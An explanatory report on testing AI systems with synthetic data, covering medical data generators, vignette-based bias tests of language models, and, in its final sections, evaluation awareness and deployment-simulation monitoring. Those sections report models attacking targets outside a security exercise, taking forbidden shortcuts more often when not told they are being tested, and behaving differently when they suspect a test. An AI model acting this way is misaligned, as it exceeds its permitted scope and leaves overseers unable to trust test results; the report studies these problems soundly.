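McDuff, Curran and Kadambi (2023), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, use the pulse of blood through the body to compare physical simulators with learned generators. A physical simulator needs equations for blood flow, which take expertise to write and are useful for little else. But the tester sets the heart rate, and so knows the exact answer that a model estimating heart rate should give. A learned generator takes less work and usually matches real data more closely, but it may be hard to find which of its parameters control the heart rate.

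Edited images are useful for testing the audit itself. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a version of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to which researchers added artificial marks that made a model perform worse on some images. The researchers therefore knew which groups of images an audit should find. An audit with information about only one of the two types of mark found a gap in performance but missed a much larger one caused by the other type.

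### Synthea and simulated rare diseases

Synthea is an open-source program that simulates patients from birth to the present. Medical experts write a module for each disease, with steps such as the first symptom, a visit to a doctor, a test and a prescription. Each step has a probability or a range of values. In a simplified module for cystic fibrosis, the program would draw the age at diagnosis from one distribution and the sweat chloride level from another, between 60 and 80 mmol/L. Synthea uses no real patient's record, and the label is the disease whose module the simulated patient went through.

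*SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) presents an interface that turns a Synthea module for a common disease into one for an invented rare disease. In the European Union, a rare disease affects about 1 person in 2,000, so a random test set of 10,000 patients would contain only about five such patients. The interface lets the user shift and widen the distributions in every step of a module at once. With the range shift set to 2, a value that normally lies between 25 and 50 could end up between 50 and 75, so the developers advise settings between 1 and 1.5 for small changes. In their example, they slightly modified the bronchitis module to create a second disease whose patients largely overlapped with the bronchitis patients on a chart. A tester can then make the diseases more or less alike to find the point at which a classifier can no longer distinguish them.

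An error rate measured this way shows how well the classifier handles a difference of a chosen size. Whether any real disease differs from bronchitis by that amount is a medical question, and Truong and Röttger say their data are not meant to help people understand a particular disease. They also warn that Synthea produces "idealized" histories, while the records of real patients with rare diseases often have gaps and misleading information. In *Patient-Zero*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored Synthea's records at 79.66 out of 100 for clinical consistency and 35.32 for completeness, lower on both than any of the three collections of real records they scored. They were promoting a rival generator, but their result fits that warning.

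### 3S Testing step by step

A tester who has some real records of a rare group, but too few, can try to get more out of them with a learned generator. The best-known method is 3S Testing, which van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, designed for tabular data. The name stands for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. It works as follows:

1. Train a conditional generator, one that can produce records with requested values, on the real test set, including its labels. The researchers used CTGAN, in which one neural network produces records while another learns to distinguish them from real ones.
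2. Request many records from the group of interest, such as women over 90. The generator fills in the other features and the label.
3. Run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the generated labels.
4. Repeat the first three steps with K generators that start from different random values.

If Aₖ is the model's score on the records from generator k, the final estimate and its variance are

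μ̂ = (1/K) Σ Aₖ

σ̂² = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (Aₖ − μ̂)²

The reported interval is μ̂ ± 2σ̂. For example, if five generators give accuracies of 0.74, 0.78, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.76, the mean μ̂ is 0.75 and the standard deviation σ̂ is about 0.026. The interval then runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.80.

Over 20 random splits of five datasets, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test set and contained the true value more often. But σ̂ measures only how much the generators' estimates differ. All K generators are trained on the same test set, so if its few records of a group are unrepresentative, or if every generator has the same error, the interval can be narrow and miss the true value.

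### How a generator can help without new data

The generator in 3S Testing is trained only on the test set, but its records could give a better estimate for a small group than the test set itself, because the generator learns from all 10,000 records, while accuracy measured directly on a group of 20 depends only on those 20. If kidney function affects survival in much the same way at every age, the generator can learn that relationship from everyone and use the 20 women over 90 only to learn how they differ.

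This makes the estimate more stable but can also push it in the wrong direction. The usual way to combine the two effects is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

For the 20 women, the estimate from real records is unbiased, with a standard error of about 0.09. Suppose the generator's estimate is 0.05 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its typical error is √(0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.058, which is smaller than 0.09. With 400 real records, the standard error would be 0.02, and the generator's typical error would have to fall to about a third of its current size to match it.

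Generating a million synthetic women instead of a thousand would not help much. It would reduce the random variation from sampling, but the generator would still be biased and still depend on the original 20 records.

The method must fail when a group's outcomes follow a rule that the generator can't learn from the other groups. For example, a drug might help most patients but harm women over 90 with kidney disease. If the data include only 20 such women, a generator may well produce women who benefit from the drug like most patients. The model under test probably learned the same rule from its own training data, so its predictions would agree with the generated labels, and it would score well on the patients it puts at risk. The K generators would probably agree with one another too.

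A general check of the generator's quality is unlikely to reveal this. Van Breugel and colleagues choose their generator by measuring the overall distance between generated and real records, and 20 records out of 10,000 have very little effect on that distance. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also notes that a generator can match the overall averages and correlations while distorting small groups.

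Having too few records is also a problem when the rule is the same. When van Breugel and colleagues reduced groups to fewer than ten records in the test set, the intervals became 0.1 to 0.2 wide. They advise collecting more real data then. With a very large group, the method was no better than using the real records and only added computing time.

### Results for small groups

To check their estimates, van Breugel and colleagues needed the model's true accuracy in each group, so they kept back a large reference set of real records that neither the model nor the generator saw. They list 8,400 records for training the model, 2,100 for the test set and 19,600 for the reference set, and they repeated the experiment with ten different test sets. They compared their estimates with those from the real test set alone and from an earlier statistical method that models the distribution of the model's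 scores.

For small groups defined by one feature, such as race or employment status, the synthetic estimates were generally closer to the reference than either baseline. Adding the real records to the synthetic ones almost always improved the estimates. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error across three types of model was 11.90 with synthetic data and 20.29 with the real test set alone.

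That comparison left out intersecting groups with fewer than 100 records, so it provides no evidence about the very small groups for which people most want the method. The figure of 20.29 is also surprisingly large. If it is in percentage points of accuracy, as it appears to be, small samples alone can't explain it, because with 100 records the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points and the average error should be about 4. Something else must have contributed to the gap between the test set and the reference, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from lower variance.

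The choice of generator matters at least as much as the method. The researchers compared three on the racial groups in US census data.

| Group's share of the records | Error with CTGAN (points) | Error with a normalizing flow | Error with TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.28 | 16.25 | 25.93 |
| 9% | 17.64 | 26.35 | 35.40 |
| 3% | 2.96 | 20.50 | 24.05 |
| 1% | 1.14 | 27.14 | 33.00 |
| 1% | 1.03 | 26.04 | 37.69 |

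CTGAN's estimates were very accurate for four of the groups, including the two smallest. But its estimate was off by nearly 18 points for the second-largest group, which would have about 190 records in a test set of 2,100. If the model's accuracy on that group were 80%, an estimate from those real records would typically be within about 3 points of the true value. The other two generators gave useless estimates even for the largest group. A tester who picked one of them and looked only at the final accuracy could not have known that the estimates were useless.

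### Simulating a different population

The same generator can produce a population that differs from the one in the records. Write z for a whole record, including its label. The tester chooses the part z_c whose distribution will change, for example age, and the generator supplies the rest, z_r:

pˢ(z) = p(z_r | z_c) · pˢ(z_c)

Here pˢ(z_c) is the new distribution of the chosen part, and p(z_r | z_c) is the distribution of everything else given that part, which the generator learned from the original records. To simulate a hospital whose patients are ten years older on average, the tester could add ten years to every age in the data, then have the generator fill in a plausible blood pressure, history and outcome for each new age. Repeating this with shifts of different sizes shows how quickly the model gets worse as the shift grows.

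The formula assumes that 80-year-olds at the new hospital are like 80-year-olds at the old one. If those at the new hospital are healthier or receive a different treatment, the simulated hospital will be wrong no matter how good the generator is.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on prostate cancer patients. They trained the generator and seven kinds of model on American records. They then took the distributions of a few features from British records, generated the remaining features and the outcomes, and used the resulting data to predict how accurate each model would be in Britain. They did the same with Covid-19 patients in Brazil, training on records from the south and predicting accuracy in the north.

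| Method | Information from the new population | Mean error, US to UK | Mean error, southern to northern Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | distributions of a few features | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Original test set, unchanged | none | 0.258 | 0.226 |
| Rejection sampling | distributions of a few features | 0.180 | 0.142 |
| Three specialised methods | every feature, but no labels | 0.201 to 0.249 | 0.163 to 0.190 |

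Rejection sampling selects real records from the old population so that the chosen features have the same distribution as in the new population. It often has to reuse the same few records many times, which makes the results erratic. Specialised methods use the model's confidence on the new patients, or give more weight to old records that resemble those patients.

An error of 0.023 means the predicted accuracy was off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The synthetic data also ranked the models correctly, so a British hospital could have used it to choose the best one. In Brazil the average error was nearly as low, but for the neural network the error was 0.178, while one of the specialised methods was off by only 0.033.

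The American and British test was easier than a real transfer because the researchers selected, from each country, equal numbers of patients who had survived and who had died, although 94% of patients in the American data had survived. This removed any difference in death rates, which a hospital adopting a foreign model would have to deal with. The method also needed enough information about the new patients. When the researchers used only one feature of the British patients, the assumption behind the formula did not hold. The estimates improved as they used more features, up to four.

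### Checks on intensive-care records

More recent studies have compared synthetic test sets with large real ones. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, used the first 24 hours of records from two American intensive-care databases, with 113,380 and 38,129 patients. They divided the patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, 80% of the records served as the reference and the other 20% as the small test set that an ordinary tester might have. The synthetic test set was as large as the reference.

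With the best generator, synthetic patients reduced the average error in AUROC for deaths from 0.075 to 0.050 in the larger database and from 0.142 to 0.081 in the smaller one. They were more accurate than the small real test set in 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the database and the outcome. Two weaker generators were more accurate in only 44% to 72% of groups. Even with the best generator, the small real test set was at least as good in roughly one group in five, and a tester would not know which groups these were.

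These figures probably overstate how well the synthetic data works. The researchers trained the generator on the same pool of records from which they took the reference, so its training data included the patients whose results it was supposed to predict. A tester with only the small test set could not train such a generator. The 3S Testing experiments were fairer in this respect because they trained the generator only on the test set.

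The study also shows that realistic data don't necessarily make a good test. TimeDiff's records were the hardest to tell from real ones, but another generator gave more accurate test results overall. When models predicted deaths in the larger database, training on TimeDiff's patients instead of real ones lowered AUROC on real patients by only 0.003. But a model trained on real patients had an AUROC on TimeDiff's patients that differed by 0.019 from its AUROC on real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because generators smooth away unusual patients, and a model can adapt to the smoother data only while it is being trained.

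### Checks on chest scans

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, the same team (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) then trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to produce slices of chest CT scans from short descriptions. Each description gave the patient's age and sex and whether the scan was normal or showed signs of Covid-19, which served as the label. The team tested five classifiers on 71,037 generated slices, a reference set of 71,037 real slices, and a smaller test set of 16,761 real slices.

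The measure was a correlation between predictions and labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The results depended on how many real slices the small test set had for each group.

| Real slices of the group | Average error, generated images | Average error, small real test set |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

This is to be expected if generated images reduce variance but add bias. The limit of 1,500 slices isn't a general rule, and the researchers say that others would have to work it out again for their own generator. It is also less data than it sounds, since one patient contributes many slices and the whole small test set came from 187 patients.

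The generated images ranked the seven groups that could be compared in the same order of performance as the reference, while the ranking from the small real test set had a correlation of only 0.61 with the reference. That suggests using generated images to decide which groups to investigate, and real images to measure how large the problem is.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the generator's training images made up about 70% of the pool from which the researchers drew the reference, so the generator had again been trained on much of the reference data. Second, a separate classifier identified the requested age group from the generated images only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five groups. Either the images largely failed to reflect the requested age, or age is hard to see in a slice of lung. In the first case, the images used to test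 the model on "women under 20" may not have represented that group.

### Images that were too easy

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports a much worse result. It trained image classifiers on pictures from 13 generators and tested each one on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. Training on pictures from Qwen gave 97.9% accuracy on the generated test set and 9.9% on the real one. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. The gap probably arises because generated pictures of different objects are easier to tell apart than real ones.

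These classifiers had learned from the same generator that tested them, so the gap is larger than one would expect for a model trained on real data. It is still a serious warning for teams that use one generator for both training and testing. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found a less extreme pattern among models trained in the usual way on synthetic data, where those with higher errors on synthetic cases tended to have higher errors on real ones. But it was also possible to construct classifiers that did well on synthetic cases and badly on real ones, which testing on synthetic data alone would not have revealed.

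### Using the few real cases as a check

Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) described checking the quality of synthetic data as subjective, mostly manual and a constant bottleneck. One had no clear way to confirm that the data reflected underrepresented groups. This problem is hard to avoid because the groups that most need synthetic cases have the fewest real cases for comparison.

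A tester can get some evidence of how accurate a generator's estimates are for rare groups by creating an artificial shortage in a larger group. The tester takes a group with 2,000 real records, hides all but 20, trains the generator on what remains, and compares its estimate of the model's accuracy with the model's actual accuracy on the hidden records. Repeating this for several groups shows how large the generator's errors tend to be when a group has only 20 records. The test can't rule out that the truly rare group follows a different rule, but it avoids the overlap that weakens both studies by Ibrahim and colleagues.

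The few real cases can also correct the synthetic estimate. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) describes earlier work that combined a little human data with a lot of synthetic data to get better estimates than the human data gave alone. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on simulated survey respondents, argues that scarce human data are better used for such corrections than for improving the generator. It also recommends choosing the groups before looking at any synthetic data and reporting the worst group's error alongside the average. Otherwise, a team could test many groups and report only those where the synthetic results looked good.

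### What regulators accept

PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, takes the strictest position in *Annex 22*, a European draft on the manufacture of medicines. The draft covers AI models that make critical decisions in factories, such as whether to reject a batch. It says that generating test data or labels is "not recommended" and that any use should be "fully justified". But it also requires test data to include all subgroups and all common and rare variations, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. A manufacturer with a very rare kind of defect may struggle to meet both demands, and might have to produce defective samples on purpose.

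The text is not final. The European Medicines Agency held an expert workshop on it on 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to the agency's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*. SciLife, a software vendor, reports that the agency aimed to send a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and that there was no confirmed date for it to take effect.

For medical devices, the British approach is more open. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of an expert group that the UK regulator, the MHRA, convened with the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation. The document, which is not official guidance, lists testing rare and extreme cases among the legitimate uses of synthetic data, but says that in most cases the evidence should not consist of synthetic data alone. The riskier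 the device, the less its maker should rely on such data.

The group distinguishes four levels of reliance on synthetic data, from supplementing a large real dataset to serving as the main evidence, with no further real data or expert adjustment. 3S Testing for a small group would probably fall at the third level, where a manufacturer uses interpolation to make up for limited real data. The manufacturer would have to explain how the generator works, how it differs from the model under test, and where reasonable extrapolation ends. It might also have to collect more data on real patients after the device goes on sale.

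Reich and colleagues also ask whether the synthetic data are independent enough of the data used to train the device. 3S Testing has an advantage here because it trains its generator on the test set. If a manufacturer instead trained the generator on the device's training data, the synthetic patients could repeat the gaps and errors the device had learned.

The MHRA has tried some of this through its AI Airlock, a programme for testing new devices under supervision. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes a trial in which Philips used a language model to write synthetic radiology reports, then compared them with real ones using software and human experts. The reports were promising, but a second language model meant to judge their quality had limitations. The NHS says companies in the programme's virtual test environment may use synthetic or simulated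 data as well as old patient records.

According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on devices with AI asks manufacturers to describe how they collected their test data, how they established the correct answers, and whether the data are independent and representative. A manufacturer could describe a generator in those terms, but saying that the generator produced the labels would be a weak account of how the manufacturer established the correct answers.

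## Invented cases for language models

A language model works on text, so a tester has to describe a fictional patient in words. The model gets a few sentences about a 68-year-old who has been thirsty and tired for weeks, rather than a table row with age 68, BMI 31 and glucose 121, and it replies in sentences too. Researchers call such a short written case a vignette. They often use vignettes to test whether a model's advice changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's income.

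### From a row of values to a story

A slider changes a single number, but changing one fact in a story can mean editing the text in many places. Making a male patient female means changing every "he" and "his", and perhaps removing a prostate operation. Testers usually handle this with a template. They write the story once, leave blanks for the details that will vary, and have a program fill them in. For example, "A 58-year-old [man/woman] with [good/no] insurance has had chest pain for 40 minutes" gives four versions. Somebody still has to read a sample of the results, because templates, like sliders, can produce impossible patients.

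A story also has no fixed list of features. A tabular model receives a glucose value or a missing-value marker for every patient, but when a story doesn't mention income, a language model fills it in from patterns in its training data. A version that omits income is a useful baseline, but it doesn't describe a patient with an average income.

To count how often a model sends patients to hospital, the tester has to put each reply into a category. If the model must choose from a list, its answers are easy to score, but this changes the task. Letting it reply freely keeps the task natural, but then people or a second model have to sort the replies, and they will make some mistakes.

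### Stories, versions and runs

In a factorial design, every story appears with every combination of the details under study. With two sexes, two income levels and two wordings (a doctor's and a patient's), each story has eight versions with the same medical facts, so a hundred stories give 800 texts.

Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same text can get different replies. If a model wrongly sends a certain patient home 20% of the time, one run will miss the fault 80% of the time, but five runs will all miss it only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Running each text five times gives 100 × 8 × 5 = 4,000 answers.

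The 4,000 answers are not independent, because the 40 answers about one patient with chest pain will mostly agree. Suppose half of all answers recommend a scan, but the share varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.40, since some patients obviously need one and others obviously don't. With 100 stories, the standard error of the overall share is then about 0.40/√100 = 0.04, five times the √(0.25/4,000) ≈ 0.008 given by the formula for independent answers. Writing more stories would reduce this error far more than running the same ones again.

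For comparisons between versions, the similarity is an advantage. For each story i, the tester subtracts the share of scans in the low-income versions from the share in the high-income versions:

dᵢ = shareᵢ(high income) − shareᵢ(low income)

Each share comes from 20 answers, and whatever makes this patient need a scan more than other patients cancels out in the difference dᵢ. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 across 100 patients, their average has a standard error of 0.10/√100 = 0.01, so a gap of three percentage points is three standard errors and probably real. A tester who treated the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated patients would calculate a standard error of √(0.40²/100 + 0.40²/100) ≈ 0.057, and the same gap would look like noise.

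The groups no longer match if some versions of a story are left out. For example, if a model refuses to answer about homeless patients more often than about others, and the tester deletes the refusals, the homeless group will lack stories that the other groups still contain. It is better to count a refusal as a separate kind of answer.

### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

Omar, Soffer and colleagues applied this design to 500 emergency department vignettes in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. Each vignette had 24 versions, one with no identity given and 23 with different social or demographic identities. The researchers asked nine models how urgent each case was, what further tests to do, how to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health. They report 432,000 answers, which equals 500 × 24 × 9 × 4, so each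 model answered each question about each version once. Without repeats, a single changed answer could come from either the patient's identity or chance, but chance affects averages over 500 vignettes much less.

The same group then published a larger study, which gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds each and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. This mix is valuable because a gap that appears in both halves can't be an artefact of how someone invented the synthetic cases.

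The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the text described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

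With 32 backgrounds, chance alone would produce one or two "significant" differences per question at the usual 5% level, but the patterns remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The sixfold ratio is harder to interpret without the underlying rates. An increase from 1% to 6% of patients and one from 10% to 60% are both sixfold, but the second affects ten times as many people.

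The differences show that the models were inconsistent, but not which version of a case got the right advice. Rich patients may have had too many scans, or poor patients too few. Some differences could be reasonable. For example, a doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. The review found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences, which is a good argument against most of them, and it is hard to think of a medical reason for giving rich patients more scans.

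The pattern also depends on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication. Education made less difference than sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

In a later study, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) also varied the medical content. They built 100 emergency cases from diagnostic guidelines and wrote a neutral version of each and 33 versions with a patient background, 3,400 texts in all. They also tested whether the amount of clinical detail made a difference. This matters because a model with few medical facts to go on may rely more on who the patient is.

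### ChatGPT Health and the exam format

Comparing versions can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in all of them, so the tester also needs an outside standard.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on invented cases. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors independently rated the urgency of each vignette on a four-level scale, from home care to going to an emergency department immediately. TechBriefly (2026) reports that they worked from the guidelines of 56 medical societies. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied race, gender, social dynamics and barriers to care such as a lack of insurance. The study collected one reply to each version, for a total of 960.

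The tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than the doctors had. These included diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. The tool did better on moderately urgent cases. The patient's race and gender had no clear effect, but anchoring, in which an early remark biases later judgement, had a strong one. A study that tested only for demographic gaps might have rated the tool favourably.

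The figure of 52% is less precise than one from 960 independent replies would be, because only some of the 60 stories were emergencies and each appeared 16 times. The result also depends on how the researchers asked. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam. Unlike a chatbot someone uses at home, the model had to reply with a letter from A to D, and the instructions restricted its use of its own knowledge and stopped it from asking questions.

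Researchers can test this objection by varying the format too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran 17 scenarios on five general models, collecting 1,275 answers in exam style and 850 to messages that a patient might send. With 15 exam-style answers and 10 patient-style answers for each scenario and model, they could measure how much the answers varied, which the original study could not. Their results can't be used to work out the correct figure for ChatGPT Health, because the five models were different products and the 17 scenarios were only part of the original set.

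Language models don't always do better under more natural conditions. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but did far worse when real people supplied the information. Some of them left things out or misunderstood the reply. The model also contributed by fixing on a single term or replying differently to similar symptoms. An exam can therefore make a chatbot look worse than it is by preventing it from asking questions, or better than it is by giving it a complete, orderly history that few patients would provide.

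### Names and other loaded phrases

Tests of hiring use the same design, with CVs in place of patients. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three language models that rank CVs by how well they match a job description. They took more than 500 real CVs and 500 job descriptions, and gave the CVs names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages count the comparisons that showed a preference, so they don't measure how much a name lowers an applicant's chance of an interview.

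Wilson and Caliskan also found that the choice of CV depended on how common a name was and how long the CV was. It is generally hard to change only one thing in a text. A name suggests sex, ethnicity, age, religion and social class, and a rare name may affect a model just because it is rare. If swapping one name for another changes the ranking, any of these could be the reason. Using dozens of names per group, with similar frequencies in each group, removes most of the effects peculiar to single names, but it can't separate ethnicity from class if the names that signal one usually signal the other.

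The alternative is to state the attribute directly, as in "a high-income patient". This leaves less doubt about what has changed, but few patients describe themselves that way and few doctors write it in their notes. The phrase may stand out enough that the model treats it as a hint about the question's purpose.

Before blaming a difference in answers on the attribute, the tester should measure how often answers change when only the wording does. This takes one extra version of each story, with the same facts in slightly different words. If changing "man" to "woman" alters 4% of the answers and changing "has had a cough for three days" to "has been coughing for three days" also alters 4%, the rate alone is no evidence of bias. The direction of the changes still matters, because bias would push most answers the same way, while paraphrasing should push them both ways about equally.

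A detail left out of an invented case can greatly change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes difficult simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI counted how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Both figures are useful, but anyone who quotes the 12% as a property of the model should add that the instructions didn't mention internet access.

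### Stories that a model wrote

Writing a hundred cases by hand is slow, so many testers have a language model write them. Any skew in the model's output then carries over into the test. In the Chinese study, models wrote cases for medical teaching, and Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to underrepresent ethnic minorities. A test set from such a model would have too few of these patients, even though nobody chose to leave them out.

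The tester can prevent this problem by setting every patient's sex, age and ethnicity before the model writes anything. The links between patients and diseases are harder to control. If the model tends to give a disease to patients of one sex, its stories will repeat that stereotype, and a second model trained on similar text may well have the same bias. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, checked for such patterns by having several models write health records for 20 diseases and examining the records for completeness and for gender or racial bias. A tester can check a new set of stories in an afternoon by counting patients by sex and ethnicity for each disease and comparing the counts with hospital statistics.

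Model-written stories, like textbook ones, also tend to be tidy. They list the symptoms in order, describe the important one clearly and include every vital sign. Real notes have abbreviations, typos, copied paragraphs, missing readings and sometimes contradictory entries. Tidy cases can be too easy, because a writer who knows the diagnosis will usually mention little beyond the facts that point to it.

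A tester can measure how much this matters by adding an untidy version of each story, for example with two vital signs deleted and an irrelevant old complaint added. The effect may be smaller for language models than for older methods. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used for emergency triage handled missing data and changes in the kind of data better than conventional machine learning did. But the real people in the study that UCSF described also caused problems other than missing readings.

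### Models that recognise a test

A model of tabular data can't tell whether a row describes a real patient, but a language model may recognize a tidy story as a test, because its training data includes many exams, benchmarks and papers about testing. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It became widely known in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

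The easiest of several ways to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested is to read its written reasoning and count the cases in which it mentions a test. This requires a rule for what counts as a mention. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", but does not count every use of the word "test", since a programmer's assistant uses it routinely in its work. The method also requires access to the reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which studied how changes to a scenario affect the odds of such remarks, could analyse only some of its models because the developers of the others showed only summaries of the reasoning or none of it.

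A model may also register signs of a test without mentioning them. Researchers check for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values at one layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on six models. In all six, the probe at the best layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This shows that the network carries information that separates the two sets of prompts, but the network may not use that information when it answers. The probe may also be picking up a difference in style, such as longer or more formal prompts.

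The table gives rates of spoken awareness from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, used six invented scenarios, while OpenAI's own figures come from replays of real programming tasks.

| Material | Model | Share with spoken awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original programming tasks | a mix of models | 0.76% |
| Replays of those tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
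| Replays of those tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The newer model mentioned tests more often on both kinds of material, and much more often on the invented scenarios than on the replays. This would be expected if invented scenarios are easier to recognise, but the two sets also differed in subject and probably in how the testers counted.

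The trend has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November report, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores are bad news because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. His view goes further than the evidence, since nobody has measured how much the awareness affected the scores. But the similar scores also can't show that the two models behave equally well in ordinary use.

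### Whether the behaviour changes

Recognising a test affects the results only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, with open models, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers. A third changed the awareness directly inside the networks and found effects that differed between models in size and direction. Models that mention tests also often behave more safely, but this correlation may arise because more careful models write more about their situation.

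A tester can add a sentence telling the model it is in a test and see whether its behavior changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added such a line to a task in which the model could take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work, and it concerns a single line of text. Still, the difference for Fable 5.2 is large, so a low rate of cheating on a benchmark that is obviously a test may be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

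The 34% figure is uncertain. The model may also have treated some runs without the line as possible tests, in which case the rate in real use could be higher. And a model told that it is being tested may react to the announcement itself, which no real user would make.

Conversely, a model might behave carelessly because it wrongly believes that it is in a toy environment, as OpenAI points out in its report on GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's security exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted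 scope. A model's statement that its environment is simulated is therefore a weak reason to excuse what it does next. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects what the model does.

Until such questions have answers, a good result on a test the model recognises as a test deserves less weight than a bad one. Apollo said that with so much awareness of being tested and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the test should be treated much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

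### Cases built from real use

If invented scenarios are too easy to recognise, a tester can start from real ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. The procedure, which it calls deployment simulation, works like this:

1. Take a recorded task and keep the conversation exactly as it was, up to the agent's last turn.
2. Have the model under test produce a new last turn.
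3. When the model tries to use a tool, such as a command that reads a file, have another language model supply the result. It can run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace to get the details right.
4. Have a monitor rate the model's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original and the replay of each task and asked which was real. The judge picked the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, so the replays were convincing but not perfect. The judge is older than the model under test and may miss clues that the newer model would detect.

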